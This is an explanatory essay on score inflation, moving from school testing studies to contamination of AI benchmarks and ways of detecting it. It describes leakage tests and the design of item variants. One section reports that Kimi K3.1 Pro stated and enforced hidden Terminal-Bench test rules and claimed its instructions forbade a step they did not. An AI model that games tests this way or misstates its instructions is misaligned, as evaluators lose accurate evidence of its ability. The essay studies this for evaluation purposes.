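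Suppose a mathematics course is half algebra and half geometry, but the test covers only algebra. A teacher moves lessons from geometry to algebra, and students gain 20 points in algebra and lose 10 in geometry. The test score rises by 20 points but the average across the course rises by only 5, so 15 points of the gain are inflation, even though the students are better at algebra. Koretz and Béguin call this shift in teaching reallocation. Coaching instead focuses on details of the test that are unimportant in themselves. For example, questions on Pythagoras's theorem usually have whole-number answers, so one Massachusetts preparation book told students to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A student who remembers these can often find the missing side without understanding the theorem.

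Neither practice requires seeing the test in advance. A developer who trains a model heavily on competition mathematics because popular benchmarks consist of it is reallocating. The model may become very good at competition problems, but its score will then overstate its ability in mathematics as a whole. Searching the training data for copied test items would not reveal this problem.

Testing agencies make their tests predictable partly on purpose, because similar tests are easier to compare from year to year. But Koretz and Béguin cite a 2004 study of the GRE, the American graduate admissions exam, in which questions that shared both their mathematics and their style with other questions were generally easier than questions that shared only the mathematics.

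### A district that changed its test

The clearest early evidence comes from Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*. They studied third-graders in a large, poor urban district, kept anonymous by agreement. The district had used one conventional multiple-choice commercial test, Test C, until spring 1986, and then switched to another, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools, where teachers had been preparing them for Test B.

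The table gives the median school's score in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is typical of an American pupil seven months into third grade, which was about when the district held its tests.

| Subject | Test C, 1986 | Test B, 1987 | Test B, 1990 | Test C, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Vocabulary | 3.8 | Not given | 3.6 | 3.4 |

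Published mathematics scores fell by about half a school year when the district changed tests and recovered within four years. But on the old test, Test C, the schools' scores had fallen by about four months. After the researchers adjusted for Test C's older national comparison group, the median school scored about six months lower on it than on Test B. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower, including one that scored more than three years lower. Among the roughly 750 pupils who took both tests in 1990, the median mathematics score was at the 67th percentile nationally on Test B and the 51st on Test C.

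The reading results are less clear. Scores on Test C had dropped by four months since 1986, but Test B scores had barely recovered, so in 1990 the median school did about equally well on both. The researchers had expected mathematics to show more inflation, as it had in earlier national data.

They also checked whether pupils had simply tried less hard on a test that did not count. A separate group took a second version of Test B a few weeks after the one that counted, and their median scores on the two versions were within one month, or two percentile points, of each other. Changes in the school population could not explain the decline either, because minority enrolment in the typical school had changed by less than two percentage points.

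Pupils did as well on the second version of Test B as on the original, although the questions were different. Their preparation carried over to new questions that followed the same plan, but much less to another test of the same subject. New items that imitate a benchmark too closely could therefore fail to detect score inflation. The comparison is an imperfect check on motivation, because practice on the first version may have raised scores on the second and hidden some loss of effort, and only about 135 pupils took both.

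The researchers also wrote an alternative test with the same content as Test B but different kinds of question, some open-ended. They calibrated it in two other districts to allow for the harder format. Pupils scored 15 percentile points lower on the alternative test than on Test B in mathematics and 7 points lower in reading.

These results were preliminary and came from one district and one grade. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this line of research, objects that nobody can identify the district or the tests, and attributes inflated scores to lax test security rather than high stakes. The dispute over causes matters less for benchmarks, because a public benchmark has no security and often has high stakes too.

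### State gains and national tests

Larger comparisons use an audit test, which is a second, unfamiliar test of the same ability. In the United States this is usually the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to samples of pupils. Schools have little reason to prepare for it because it has no consequences for them.

Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, used NAEP to check the "Texas miracle", a steep rise in scores on the state's own test, the TAAS. Texas published the questions after each round and wrote new ones every year, but each year's test looked much like the last. On NAEP reading, fourth-graders in 1998 outscored fourth-graders in 1994 by 0.13 standard deviations among white pupils and 0.15 among pupils of colour, close to the national trend. On TAAS reading, the gains were 0.31 to 0.49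 standard deviations, depending on the group.

Some of the improvement was real. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas pupils gained between 0.25 and 0.43 on NAEP, more than pupils nationally, but their gains on the TAAS were much larger. The mathematics comparison is less exact than the one for reading, because the NAEP figures cover 1992 to 1996 and the TAAS figures cover 1994 to 1998.

The two tests also showed different trends in the gap between black and white pupils. On NAEP the gap was large and growing slightly, while on the TAAS it shrank until it was about half as large as on NAEP. Part of the narrowing on the TAAS may be a ceiling effect, since some pupils already got nearly everything right and had little room to improve.

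Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the TAAS. The table shows the correlations between tests, where 1 means two tests rank everyone in nearly the same way and 0 means their scores are unrelated.

| Pair of tests | Between pupils | Between school averages |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice science and hands-on science | 0.57 | 0.88 |
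| Multiple-choice science and open-ended mathematics | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| TAAS mathematics and open-ended mathematics | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| TAAS mathematics and hands-on science | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| TAAS mathematics and TAAS reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Averaging scores by school normally strengthens the correlation between two tests, because individual luck cancels out. But when TAAS mathematics scores were averaged by school, their correlation with scores on another mathematics test almost disappeared, while they correlated closely with the schools' averages in TAAS reading. Schools that differed in how much they prepared for the TAAS would produce this pattern. The researchers are reluctant to generalise from these 20 schools, which they did not choose to represent the state. If this explanation is right, though, unequal preparation can distort rankings as well as scores. ImageNet rankings, by contrast,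 held up because all the models had trained on the same data.

Something similar happened with Kentucky's state test, KIRIS. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) cites an evaluation by Ronald Hambleton and colleagues, in which fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation while NAEP scores did not rise. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* later examined whether the Kentucky gains reflected real learning, and the 2016 paper lists it among studies that found gains on state tests two to six times as large as those on NAEP. In a survey reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), Kentucky teachers gave test preparation and familiarity much more credit for the early gains than improved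 knowledge or skills.

Real gains from school accountability programmes appear to have been small across the country. Education Week (2011) reports that a National Academies panel reviewing these programmes found average gains of about 0.08 standard deviations on outside tests such as NAEP.

### Objections to audit tests

An audit test may measure something slightly different from the test it is checking. If Texas taught topics that NAEP leaves out, pupils could learn a lot without their NAEP scores rising. Klein and colleagues did not compare the content of the two tests in detail. The 1991 study is stronger on this point, because the district had chosen Test C itself and the alternative test matched the content of Test B.

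How far gains on two tests can differ without causing concern depends partly on what people want to know. A panel for the board that oversees NAEP argued that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, since the two tests differ in format, difficulty and other ways. Koretz and Béguin reply that format is usually not part of the ability people want to measure. Parents want to know whether a child can do mathematics, so a gain that disappears when the format changes is not the gain they care about. A difference in topics is a better reason to accept mismatched gains than a difference in format.

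Another difficulty is that pupils may not try hard on a test that has no consequences, which would make a single comparison look like inflation. Trends are less affected, because a constant lack of effort lowers the first and last scores alike. The group taking the audit test can also change. Kentucky excluded a larger share of pupils from NAEP in 1998 than in 1994, when it excluded 3.9%, according to an analysis by Lauress Wise published by NCES, the federal education statistics agency. If the excluded pupils were weaker than the rest, the average would have risen without anyone learning more.

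The way evaluators run a model can affect its score, much as effort affects a student's. A developer may spend weeks finding the best prompt and computing budget for a famous benchmark, while an outsider runs the audit items with default settings. The resulting gap would look like score inflation. Running both sets of items with the same settings avoids this.

### Audit items inside the regular test

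Koretz and Béguin propose putting audit items into the regular test, so that the same pupils answer both kinds of question under the same conditions. Content audit items cover parts of the subject that the test usually omits, and style audit items cover familiar topics in unfamiliar ways. For Pythagoras's theorem, Koretz and colleagues suggest allowing a calculator and using a question whose answer is not a whole number, so that memorised ratios don't help.

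Deciding when to add audit items is difficult. Testing agencies repeat some questions from year to year, called linking items, to put scores from different years on a common scale. If coaching has made the linking items easier, the agency will mistake the effect for greater ability, and audit items that it adds later will look harder than they are. Koretz and Béguin describe five designs that handle this problem differently.

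| When the audit items enter | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In the first year, with the same items kept | All items share one scale from before any coaching | The author must guess what will become predictable, and teachers can learn the audit items |
| In the first year, as several sets used in turn | Harder to coach | The author must still guess |
| After several years | The items can target known preparation tricks | Earlier inflation stays hidden, although schools can still be compared |
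| Some in the first year and more later | The early audit items link the later ones to the original scale | Works only if the early items have stayed free of inflation |
| After several years, with calibration on pupils elsewhere | Targets known tricks and keeps one scale | Costly, and pupils elsewhere may have a different curriculum or little motivation |

New York was a good place to try the idea, because score inflation there was already well documented. The state's average eighth-grade mathematics score rose nearly seven times as much in the first three years of its testing programme as its NAEP score did over a four-year period that included those years. Koretz and colleagues ran three trials. In one they put six audit items into each form of a trial test, and in another they added up to four to each form of the real test. In the third they used questions on parts of the curriculum that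 the state had never tested.

Because the audit items might have been harder anyway, the researchers used differences in differences rather than simply comparing scores on the two kinds of item. They checked whether the gap between those scores was wider for pupils whose teachers had most reason to coach them, such as pupils who had just missed the "proficient" mark the year before. In many of the analyses the gap was wider for such pupils or in poorer schools, but in a number of others it was not. The researchers attribute this partly to small numbers of audit items and, in one trial, to small samples of pupils. The trials suggest that embedded audit items can detect inflation, but not that they do so reliably. Schools have not adopted them widely, and Nonpartisan Education Review quotes Koretz writing in 2020 that proposals of this kind "have not affected practice".

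Benchmark authors could adopt embedded audit items more easily than a state can. They can mix new items with old ones, run every model on both with the same settings, and report the two scores separately. Most existing benchmarks are already public, so their authors are in the position of a state that adds audit items after several years. Instead of calibrating on pupils elsewhere, they can run both sets of items on models that finished training before the benchmark came out. If those models score equally well on both sets and recent models score much higher on the old set, familiarity is a likely cause. This calibration assumes that the two sets would also be equally hard for a stronger model, which may be wrong, just as pupils elsewhere may have followed a different curriculum.

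A benchmark may measure ability well until developers start to compete on it, so good evidence from its first year does not settle how to read its later scores. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026) makes this point about schools, where evidence that a test is valid when little depends on it is not enough to justify using it to hold schools accountable.

The 1991 researchers could reuse an old school test because the district had stopped preparing pupils for it and the third-graders of 1990 had never seen it. But a benchmark that researchers abandoned four years ago is still on the web, and developers may train each new model on it again. Audit questions for models therefore have to be new, and they may not stay new for long, since running them on a model over the internet sends them to its developer.

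## Finding out what a model has already seen

Before writing new questions, an evaluator can try to find out which existing ones were in a model's training data. An evaluator who has access to that data can search it. If the data isn't available, they have to question the model and look for traces of the benchmark in its output, which are easier to misread than matches in the data.

### Searching the data and checking the dates

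A few developers publish their training data, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models, so anyone can search it for a benchmark's questions. These searches usually match runs of several words rather than whole questions, because copies often differ in punctuation or layout.

A match shows that the text was in the data, but someone still has to check what matched. The reading benchmark DROP, for example, takes its passages from Wikipedia, so a search may find a passage without the question or the answer. If a search finds no match, the data probably contains no close copy, though it may still contain reworded versions.

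When the training data is secret, some auditors search the web instead. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, took 513 questions from MMLU, searched for the opening of each one and examined the top five results. They flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word runs appeared there along with the correct answer, and 13.8% of the questions met this test. They regard the figure as a lower bound on how much of MMLU is online, but it is weak evidence of what any particular model has seen, because a page may have gone up after training ended and a page in the training data may since have disappeared.

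*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) therefore treats search hits only as leads. It examines nine configurations of HAL, a leaderboard for agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). A hit counted as confirmed only after an author checked the source, the benchmark and its version, and how the material could have affected the result. Such judgments are difficult even for people. Two authors independently coded 117 points about the benchmarks and agreed on 90 before discussing them.

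Checking dates requires much less access. An evaluator compares the date of an item with the model's training cutoff, the date of the latest material in its training data. An item written before the cutoff may or may not have been in the data, but one written after it cannot have been, which is the best evidence an outsider can get that the item is new to the model.

Dates can mislead, though. A published cutoff may cover only pretraining, while fine-tuning uses later material. A new exam question may be an old one with different numbers. A benchmark's items can also be older than its release date. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents complete by typing commands into a computer, came out in 2026 but mainly repaired existing tasks and removed those that had become too easy.

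### Comparing the original order with shuffled ones

A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, and some models let outsiders see these probabilities. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023), Yonatan Oren and colleagues used them to test whether a model had been trained on a benchmark. If the order of questions in a benchmark file is arbitrary, there is no reason for a model that has never seen the file to assign that order a higher probability than any other. A model trained on the file may have learned which question follows which, and so assign the original order a higher probability.

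The evaluator computes the probability of the whole file in its original order and in *m* random orders. If *k* of the shuffled versions are at least as probable as the original, then

p = (1 + *k*) / (1 + *m*)

is the chance of the original ranking so high if the model had never seen the file. With 99 shuffles that are all less probable than the original, p is 0.01.

A low p-value is strong evidence that the model trained on the benchmark in its original order, provided that order is arbitrary. If the file runs from easy to hard or groups its questions by topic, any model might assign it a higher probability than a shuffled version. A high p-value is weaker evidence that the model has not seen the benchmark, because it may have seen the questions one at a time, in a different order, or too rarely to memorise the sequence. The test also applies to the whole file, so it cannot identify which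 items a model has seen. Oren and colleagues found little evidence of widespread contamination in the public models they audited, but those models are now old.

Evaluators often want to know whether a specific test item was in a model's training data. Membership inference tries to guess this from the probabilities the model assigns to the item's text. The simplest version assumes that a model assigns unusually high probability to text it was trained on. But a model also assigns high probability to plain sentences it was not trained on, and a text that appeared once among billions may have almost no effect on its probabilities. Michael Duan and colleagues tested several such methods in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), using models with public pretraining data. In most settings the methods did barely better than guessing. Some apparent successes came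 from comparing older texts that were in the data with newer ones that were not, so the methods could have been detecting the age of the text.

### Filling in missing options

Some tests need only the model's answers. In the masked-option test, which Chunyuan Deng and colleagues introduced, the evaluator hides a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it. Knowing the subject helps in finding the right answer, but it should not be enough to reproduce the exact wording of a wrong one.

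Reddy M and Karmakar gave this test to six models, using the same 513 MMLU questions as in their web search. On average, the models reproduced the hidden option exactly for 14.2% of the questions, and at least half of its wording for 45.8%. In a companion test, the models filled in a word missing from the question itself 47.4% of the time. Reddy M and Karmakar counted a question as contaminated if a model passed either test, which gave a contamination rate of 72.5%, over five times the share their web search had flagged.

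That figure is probably much too high. For the missing word, they compare the models with someone picking at random from the whole vocabulary, who would almost never be right. But most readers could complete "light bends as it passes from air into ___" without having seen the sentence. Missing answer options are guessable too. If a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, the missing option is quite likely to be Brisbane or Perth.

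DeepSeek-R1's results also suggest a fault in the scoring. The model matched at least half of the wording of 76.6% of the hidden options but never reproduced an option or a missing word exactly. Reddy M and Karmakar interpret this as a distinctive kind of memory. However, in another of their experiments the model got only 29% of ordinary MMLU questions right, although DeepSeek had reported about 91% on the full benchmark. A scoring program that misread the model's long answers could explain both results.

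Running the test on questions a model can't have seen shows how much it can guess. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues did this in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), using newly generated questions on machine learning and finance. Three models guessed hidden options correctly much less often on these questions than on older benchmarks, but still got some right. Islam and colleagues suspect that patterns in the options helped. If the visible options are 10, 20 and 30, for example, 40 is a good guess for the hidden one.

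A positive result is therefore a success rate clearly above the rate on comparable new questions. The new questions in this experiment were an imperfect baseline, because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, Claude Opus 4.6 checked them, and both were among the three models tested. A model may be unusually good at guessing options it would have written itself. A negative result doesn't rule out exposure, since the model may have seen a copy on a forum that included the question and the right answer but none of the wrong options.

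An auditor who finds no contamination also needs to know how often the method detects it when it is present. *CleanScore* (2026) recommends that audits report this detection rate. In its experiments with deliberately contaminated models, a check based on rewording the questions missed from about half to all of the contamination's effect.

### Letting a base model continue past its answer

A base model continues whatever text it receives. Evaluators usually show it a few solved examples and then a test question. After answering, the model tends to write another question in the same format, so the evaluation software normally stops the output after the answer.

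*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), a study from the research groups GAIR and Xinxu AI, turned off the cut-off on model output and compared the text that followed with the rest of the benchmark. An item counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer together. The study ignored differences in capitalisation and spacing, but did not count paraphrases or programs that solved a problem differently from the reference solution. The researchers excluded the question and solved examples they had given the model, so that copying its input would not count as a leak.

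They tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks. The table gives the share of items that leaked on three of them.

| Benchmark | Items | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 1,319 | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |

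After answering one HumanEval problem, ERNIE-5.5-Flash, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out the next four in their original order with their reference solutions, including the misspelling "examble". After one OpenBookQA question it wrote 15 more, 14 of which matched the benchmark completely. This is much stronger evidence that a model has seen a benchmark than a correctly guessed option. It is hard to see how a model could do this without having trained on the benchmark or a copy of it. The output doesn't show whether Baidu included the benchmark deliberately or collected it by accident.

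WinoGrande is an exception because it consists of pairs of sentences that differ in a single word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can often work out the other. All four models produced matches on 12% to 15% of it, including the two with few matches elsewhere, but the study does not treat these matches as evidence of contamination.

A low leak rate is harder to interpret. HumanEval+ contains the same 164 questions as HumanEval, with more thorough tests and some different reference solutions. Only 6.1% of it leaked from ERNIE under the strict rule, but the figure would have been 98.8% if the rule had required only the question. The model had plainly seen the questions, but its solutions seldom matched the ones in the HumanEval+ file.

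### Marking leaked items wrong

The study also recomputes each benchmark score with every leaked item marked wrong and the total number of items unchanged, and calls the result an Anti-Hack score. On HumanEval, ERNIE originally scored 100%. Since 158 of the 164 items leaked, only six could still count, and the adjusted score is

6 / 164 = 3.66%

Across the 20 benchmarks, ERNIE's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, dropping it from first to last among the four models. MiMo-V2.5 fell from 80.01 to 75.03. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Hy3-preview lost only 1.5 and 1.3 points. More than a third of that came from WinoGrande, whose matches the study discounts.

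The adjusted score shows how much of a result depends on leaked items. It doesn't estimate what the model can do, because a model may remember an answer and also be able to work it out. ERNIE solved all six of the HumanEval problems that didn't leak, yet its adjusted score is below 4% on HumanEval and 78.66% on HumanEval+, which has the same questions. The model's programming ability can't differ that much between the two.

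An alternative is to leave leaked items out of the total as well. The study's figures are detailed enough to do this for ERNIE.

| Benchmark | Original score | Adjusted score | Success on leaked items | Success on the other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100% | 3.7% | 100% | 100% (6 items) |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 99% | 97% (73 items) |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | 92% | 86% (about 262 items) |
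| GPQA-Main | 59.2% | 32.8% | 76% | 50% (293 items) |

The clearest sign of inflation is on GPQA-Main, a set of graduate-level science questions, although the adjusted scores make the first three benchmarks look worse. ERNIE did far better on the leaked GPQA-Main items than on the rest, where it scored 50%. The other three models scored about the same (48% to 51%) on the whole benchmark, with no leaks detected. On OpenBookQA, ERNIE did about equally well on the leaked items and the rest, and the other models scored between 88% and 96%, again with no leaks detected. Memory may therefore have added little to ERNIE's OpenBookQA score, even though it could write out most of the benchmark.

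Six items are too few to give a precise success rate. With all six correct, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 100%. A model that trained on the whole file may also remember the answers to items it can't write out in full, so 86% on the remaining GSM8K problems could be too high. The leaked items may also have been easier to begin with. Since the adjusted score is too low and the score on the remaining items may be too high, an evaluator still needs questions written after training.

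### Hidden test rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

The same study also looks for contamination from later stages of training in Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot released this model in October 2026 with weights that anyone can download. On 3 November, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker published the technical report *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules* through R40 Research. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats a finding that originated in this report and then tries to reproduce it.

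Each Terminal-Bench task gives the agent instructions and checks its work with hidden tests. Schaeffer and Räuker found that in 23.3% of its attempts, K3.1 stated rules that existed only in the hidden tests, as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did so. When someone edited a task file to contradict such a rule, K3.1 kept applying the old one, a mistake similar to one people made in the water-jar experiments.

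The GAIR researchers ran their own version on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one attempt at each task. They also tried a more direct approach, writing the start of the model's reasoning to get it to list the instructions it had received.

| Setting | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the task normally | 9 of 63 tasks | 1 of 63 |
| Listing its instructions | 34 of 66 tasks | 6 of 66 |

The numbers count the tasks in which an automatic judge found at least one apparent hidden rule. Some of these rules may be good guesses. In one task the agent had to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach, and K3.1 listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test would check. Harmony textbooks give ranges for the four voices, so a knowledgeable student might have come close. Asking a model to list its instructions can also lead it to fill gaps with plausible ones, and the six tasks for Kimi K3 may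 partly reflect this.

Guessing is a less likely explanation in a task about radioactivity in food. While solving it normally, K3.1 considered an extra correction, wrote that its instructions prohibited it, and left it out despite a doubt about the physics. The instructions contained no such prohibition, and the answer passed the hidden test. Together with the edited-file result and the large difference between the two models, this makes exposure to the tests the most likely explanation. This evidence doesn't establish how much K3.1's score depends on such rules. The GAIR researchers separately confirmed that K3.1's score falls on MaxxBench, a set of altered coding tasks, but that could happen without any leaked tests.

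### Exposure without retention

A model can be exposed to an item in its training data without retaining it. A search of the data can establish exposure but not retention. Behavioural tests, such as shuffling the order or hiding an option, detect exposure only if the model retained something from it. The two kinds of check can therefore give different results without either being wrong.

For *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Sebastian Bordt and colleagues trained small language models, with up to 1.6 billion weights, on data in which they had inserted benchmark questions up to 144 times. The effect on scores depended on how much other text the models processed. With the amount of training data then considered most efficient for a model's size, about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per weight, even a little contamination raised scores. With more than five times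 as much data, a model could forget questions it had seen 144 times. Bordt and colleagues estimated that many larger models, including Llama 3 405B, had forgotten the examples from the beginning of their training.

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, the 2026 work on deliberately contaminated models, likewise found that further training on fresh data reduced the effect. Contamination still cannot be ignored in large models, because they have little time to forget items that arrive near the end of pretraining or during fine-tuning. ERNIE could still write out most of three benchmarks when Baidu released it.

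Forgetting the wording of a question also doesn't undo everything the model learned from it. A student may forget every exercise in an algebra book and still be better at algebra. A forgotten item is therefore safer to test with than one the model can recite, but it is not equivalent to one the model has never seen.

In school, remembering what was taught is usually a success. A student who can list the eight steps from the brakes lesson has passed the retention test, and the teacher has no reason to deduct marks just because the lesson covered them. Remembering benchmark answers is a problem only because people mistakenly treat the score as evidence of what the model can do with other questions.

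Some benchmarks test remembered facts. TriviaQA has short factual questions, and a model has to have learned the answers somewhere. The benchmark is meant to reward learning them from an encyclopedia, but a model that learned them from TriviaQA's own file would seem to know more about the world in general than it does.

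## Writing new items at known distances from familiar ones

A question written after a model's training ended is new to that model, but it may differ from a familiar question only in a name or a number. Evaluators therefore need to say how their new items differ from the familiar ones. Otherwise two evaluators can test the same model for "transfer" and correctly report opposite results, because their items differ from the familiar ones in different ways.

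### Nine ways in which problems can differ

Psychologists had the same difficulty. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argue that the dispute over far transfer lasted a century partly because researchers compared studies that tested different kinds of transfer. They list nine dimensions along which a test can differ from the original learning. Three describe the content being transferred, and six describe the context. Because there are so many dimensions, they think estimating one overall effect size for far transfer is misguided.

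| Dimension | What can vary | Meaning for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | A specific procedure or a general principle | Same as for a student |
| Performance change | Accuracy, speed or choice of method | Mostly the same, with length of reasoning in place of speed |
| Memory demands | Whether the learner has to find the right method or only carry it out | Same, since a prompt can name the method or leave it out |
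| Knowledge domain | How far apart the two subjects are | Same |
| Modality | The format, such as an essay or a multiple-choice test | Same, with code and images as further formats |
| Functional context | Schoolwork or everyday life | Partly the same: an exam question or a user's request |
| Temporal context | The time between learning and test | Waiting changes nothing, but further training can |
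| Physical context | The same room or another place | No clear equivalent |
| Social context | Working alone or with others | No clear equivalent |

A student may remember a rule in the classroom and forget it in a workshop, but the location of a model's server doesn't change the text the model receives. Several copies of a model can work on a problem together, but the evaluator is then testing a different system rather than the same learner in a new social setting.

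For models, the most useful dimensions are knowledge domain, task format and task demands, including memory demands. An evaluator should vary them separately, as Mayer did with the binomial items.

### The fortress and the tumour

Two problems can look different and still have the same solution. A problem's surface features are its people, objects and setting, while its underlying structure is the set of relations that determines which solutions work.

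The standard example comes from Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*. They asked students how a doctor could use rays to destroy a stomach tumour when surgery was impossible. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

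Some students first read about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. Many roads led to it, but a large force would set off the mines on them. The general divided the army into small groups, which took different roads and arrived together. Armies and rays have little in common on the surface, but both problems are solved by dividing a force and bringing it together at the target.

Gick and Holyoak varied whether students read a story and whether the instructions hinted that it might help.

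| What students received | Number of students | Gave the several-rays solution |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| Fortress story and a hint | 47 | 76% |
| Parade story and a hint | 45 | 49% |
| Fortress story among two unrelated stories, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| Fortress story among two unrelated stories, and a hint | 12 | 92% |
| Fortress story alone, no hint | 17 | 41% |
| The same 17 students, after a hint | 17 | 76% |

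In the parade story, the general sends small groups down the same roads to the same fortress, but his aim is to impress a dictator with a parade. The two stories share nearly all their surface features and describe the general's solution in almost the same words. The parade story still helped less, probably because its problem has less in common with the doctor's.

The comparison between 20% and 92% also separates recall from transfer. Both groups had memorised the fortress story, and the group without the hint recalled slightly more of it (33.5 of its 43 parts, against 32.1). That group had learned enough to solve the problem, but most of its members didn't notice that the story was relevant. The groups were small, but the difference is very large, and Bauernschmidt later replicated the benefit of a hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

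An evaluator can run the same comparison by giving a model each new item twice, in separate sessions, once with a hint about the method and once without. If the model succeeds only with the hint, it could carry out the method but did not use it unprompted. If it fails both times, the failure has another cause.

### One question in six versions

GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, includes a question about the price of a phone call. The first item below is adapted from that question, and the others differ from the first in various ways. Suppose a model has trained on the first item.

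| Version | Item | Answer | What it keeps | What success rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same item | A phone booth charges $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes of a call and $0.50 a minute after that. How much does a 60-minute call cost? | $31 | Everything | That the model can neither recall the answer nor work it out |
| Reworded | You talk for an hour from a booth where each of the first ten minutes costs 60 cents and every later minute costs 50. What do you pay? | $31 | Story, numbers, steps and answer | Dependence on the exact wording |
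| New numbers | A phone booth charges $0.80 a minute for the first 20 minutes of a call and $0.40 a minute after that. How much does a 50-minute call cost? | $28 | Story, wording and steps | Recall of the old answer |
| New story | An empty tank fills at 0.80 litres a minute for the first 20 minutes and at 0.40 litres a minute after that. How much water is in it after 50 minutes? | 28 litres | Steps, and the numbers of the version above | A method tied to phone bills |
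| Changed condition | A phone booth charges $0.80 a minute for calls of up to 20 minutes. For longer calls, it charges $0.40 a minute for the whole call. How much does a 50-minute call cost? | $20 | Story and numbers | Repeating the old steps whatever the question asks |
| Different problem, same principle | A cyclist rides for 1 hour at 24 km an hour and then for 2 hours at 12 km an hour. What is the average speed over the whole ride? | 16 km an hour | The principle that each rate counts for as long as it applies | A method that works only for adding up a total |

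One right answer may be luck, so the last column applies to success on many items of each kind.

Rewording is the weakest test, as the *CleanScore* experiments suggested, because a model that recognises the question can still give the remembered answer. Changing the numbers is a better test, partly because some errors would then suggest recall, such as answering $31 to the third question. But a model that answers correctly could still have memorised the sequence of steps from other questions with two rates.

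The tank question uses the same numbers as the one before it and needs only one multiplication, so neither harder arithmetic nor extra work can explain a lower score. The changed condition works like the water-jar problems, where a practised method got in the way of a shorter one. Someone who repeats the old steps will answer $28.

The cyclist question is the furthest from the original. A hasty solver would average the two speeds and answer 18. But textbooks contain many questions about average speed, so this one may be very close to something else in the model's training data. A model might also solve the cyclist question and fail the version with the changed condition, so the order of the versions is only a rough guide to difficulty.

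### Templates, and numbers that made items harder

A template can produce hundreds of versions of a question. For the phone question, the author replaces the first rate, the number of minutes it covers, the second rate and the length of the call with *a*, *m*, *b* and *T*. The answer is then

cost = *a* × *m* + *b* × (*T* − *m*), provided that *m* is less than *T*

Without the last condition, the template could produce a question about a 50-minute call from a booth whose first rate covers 60 minutes. With rates of $0.80 and $0.40, the formula gives 60 × 0.80 − 10 × 0.40 = $44, but the call costs 50 × 0.80 = $40, so a model that solved the question correctly would be marked wrong.

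For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) wrote such templates for 100 GSM8K questions and generated 50 versions of each. They set conditions, such as requiring a division to give a whole number, and confirmed that each template reproduced the original answer from the original numbers. They read ten random versions per template. After testing the models, they reread any question that fewer than two models had solved, since the question might be faulty.

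GSM-Symbolic also includes sets of questions with one or two added conditions, such as a third phone rate or a discount on expensive calls, and a set with an added clause that was meant to be irrelevant. These are the percentages of right answers for four of the 25 models tested, all from 2024 and now well out of date.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One added condition | Two added conditions | Irrelevant clause |
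|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The scores don't support Mirzadeh and colleagues' suggestion that language models in general imitate reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning. New names and numbers made no difference to GPT-4o's score, and o1-preview did about as well with two added conditions as with none. The smaller models did much worse with added conditions, but those questions also take more steps, so the lower scores are not by themselves evidence of memorisation.

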